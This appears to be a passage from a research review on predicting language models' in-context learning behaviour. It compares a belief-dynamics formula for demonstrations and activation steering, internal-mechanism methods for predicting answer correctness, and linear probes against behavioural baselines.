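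Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, applied a similar idea to language models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked the model yes-or-no questions about whether it would say certain things about itself. Before each question, they gave it up to 128 demonstrations with the answers a person with a particular outlook would give, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. They then examined how likely the model's next answer was to fit that outlook.

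They treat each demonstration as evidence for the outlook, and steering as a change in how plausible the outlook was to begin with. If *N* is the number of demonstrations and *m* the strength of steering, the log-odds of an answer that fits are

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The constant *b* is the model's starting preference. The exponent is less than one, so each further demonstration counts for less than the one before. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of demonstrations at which the model starts to favour the outlook:

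$$N^* = \left(-\frac{a m + b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

With made-up values of *a* = 2, *b* = -4, $\gamma$ = 1 and $\alpha$ = 0.5, the model needs $4^2 = 16$ demonstrations to reach the crossover without steering. A steering strength of 1 lowers the number to $2^2 = 4$, and a strength of -1 raises it to $6^2 = 36$. When the prompt is near the crossover, a small change in steering can reverse the model's usual answer.

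Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants and tested the formula on steering strengths they had left out of the fit. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 across five outlooks, and the correlation for crossover points was 0.97. They found similar results when the model had to learn flipped sentiment labels from financial news sentences.

The correlations are high partly because Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to averages over many prompts, and because the left-out steering strengths come from the same smooth curves as the ones used for fitting. So the formula predicts how often the model will give a certain kind of answer, but not which statements it will agree with. Steering also worked in only one or a few layers, the formula failed at high strengths, and some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, hardly responded to steering.

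The formula resembles the split between *R* and *P*. With flipped labels and no steering, the starting preference *b* opposes the demonstrations, much as *P* does, while $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$ corresponds to *R*. Gao and Gao measured the balance at twelve demonstrations, and Bigelow and colleagues describe how it should change as more are added. Without steering, using their formula requires only the model's output probabilities.

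### What internal access adds

The evidence formula would miss the gate, because it gives the same prediction for any two prompts with the same number of demonstrations, whether or not a label repeats. But a repeated label is visible in the prompt, so a behavioural formula could include repetition as another variable. Internal access showed how repetition affects attention, but it isn't needed to use repetition to predict answers.

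Kim's regression similarly predicted the success of patches mostly from the target word's initial probability. Output probabilities are therefore a serious alternative even for predicting the outcome of an intervention.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether internal states can predict which of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers are correct better than the model's own confidence can. The most successful method starts with a task whose mechanism researchers partly understand, and uses distributed alignment search to find the part of the internal state that holds the key variable. For a new prompt, it copies this part of the state into several prompts that the model answers correctly. If the outputs for those prompts reliably change in the way the new prompt's answer implies, the method predicts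 that the model's answer to the new prompt is correct.

The table gives the chance that each method ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, where guessing would score 0.5. RAVEL is a set of factual questions, and MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions. For confidence, the table shows the best version that Huang and colleagues tried.

| Test | Output confidence | Probe on last prompt token | Copying the key variable |
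|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, usual prompts | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.924 |
| RAVEL, different demonstrations | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, usual prompts | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.785 |
| MMLU, distracting text added | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

The second row is the most relevant to in-context learning. Changing the demonstrations lowered the model's accuracy from 90% to 78% and made its confidence a less reliable predictor, but the internal method worked as well as before. Much of the advantage came from having any internal access, since an ordinary probe trained on correct and incorrect answers closed more than half of the gap between confidence and the best method. Knowing the location of the key variable added another 0.07.

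On the usual exam questions, the internal method did slightly worse than confidence. Huang and colleagues think this is because the questions cover many subjects and share little except the multiple-choice format, so researchers know only a small part of the mechanism. The exam questions are also the closest of these tests to prompts people might really write.

The method checks whether an answer is correct after the model has given it, so it doesn't predict the answer. It also requires several further runs for each prompt. Huang and colleagues suggest that Tao and colleagues' verbalization stage could serve as the known mechanism for many tasks, but didn't test this.

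*LLM Microscope* (2025) also found mixed results for text supplied as context for a question. Internal states distinguished correct from incorrect contexts significantly better than asking the model did. Asking the model often distinguished correct from irrelevant contexts about as well as internal states did, as long as the prompt didn't include the model's own answer. Irrelevant context could influence a model's answer even when the model identified it as irrelevant.

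Gao and Gao propose a low-effort way to predict accuracy on a whole task. They found that Qwen3-4B never learned to label inputs by several properties, including parity and a word's third letter, and that a linear probe couldn't decode those properties at the final token. They suggest running a probe before writing a few-shot prompt, to find out whether the model can use the distinction. They tested only a few properties, and the evidence is correlational. Training the probe also requires labelled examples, which one could instead use to measure the few-shot prompt's accuracy directly.

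No study seems to have predicted a model's few-shot labels on natural prompts from its internal mechanism better than a good behavioural baseline does. That baseline would have to include the model's answer without demonstrations, how often each label occurs, which label came last, and how similar each demonstration is to the query. The circuit studies mostly report average changes in the margin, so it isn't clear how much their measurements would improve on the baseline's prediction for a single new prompt.
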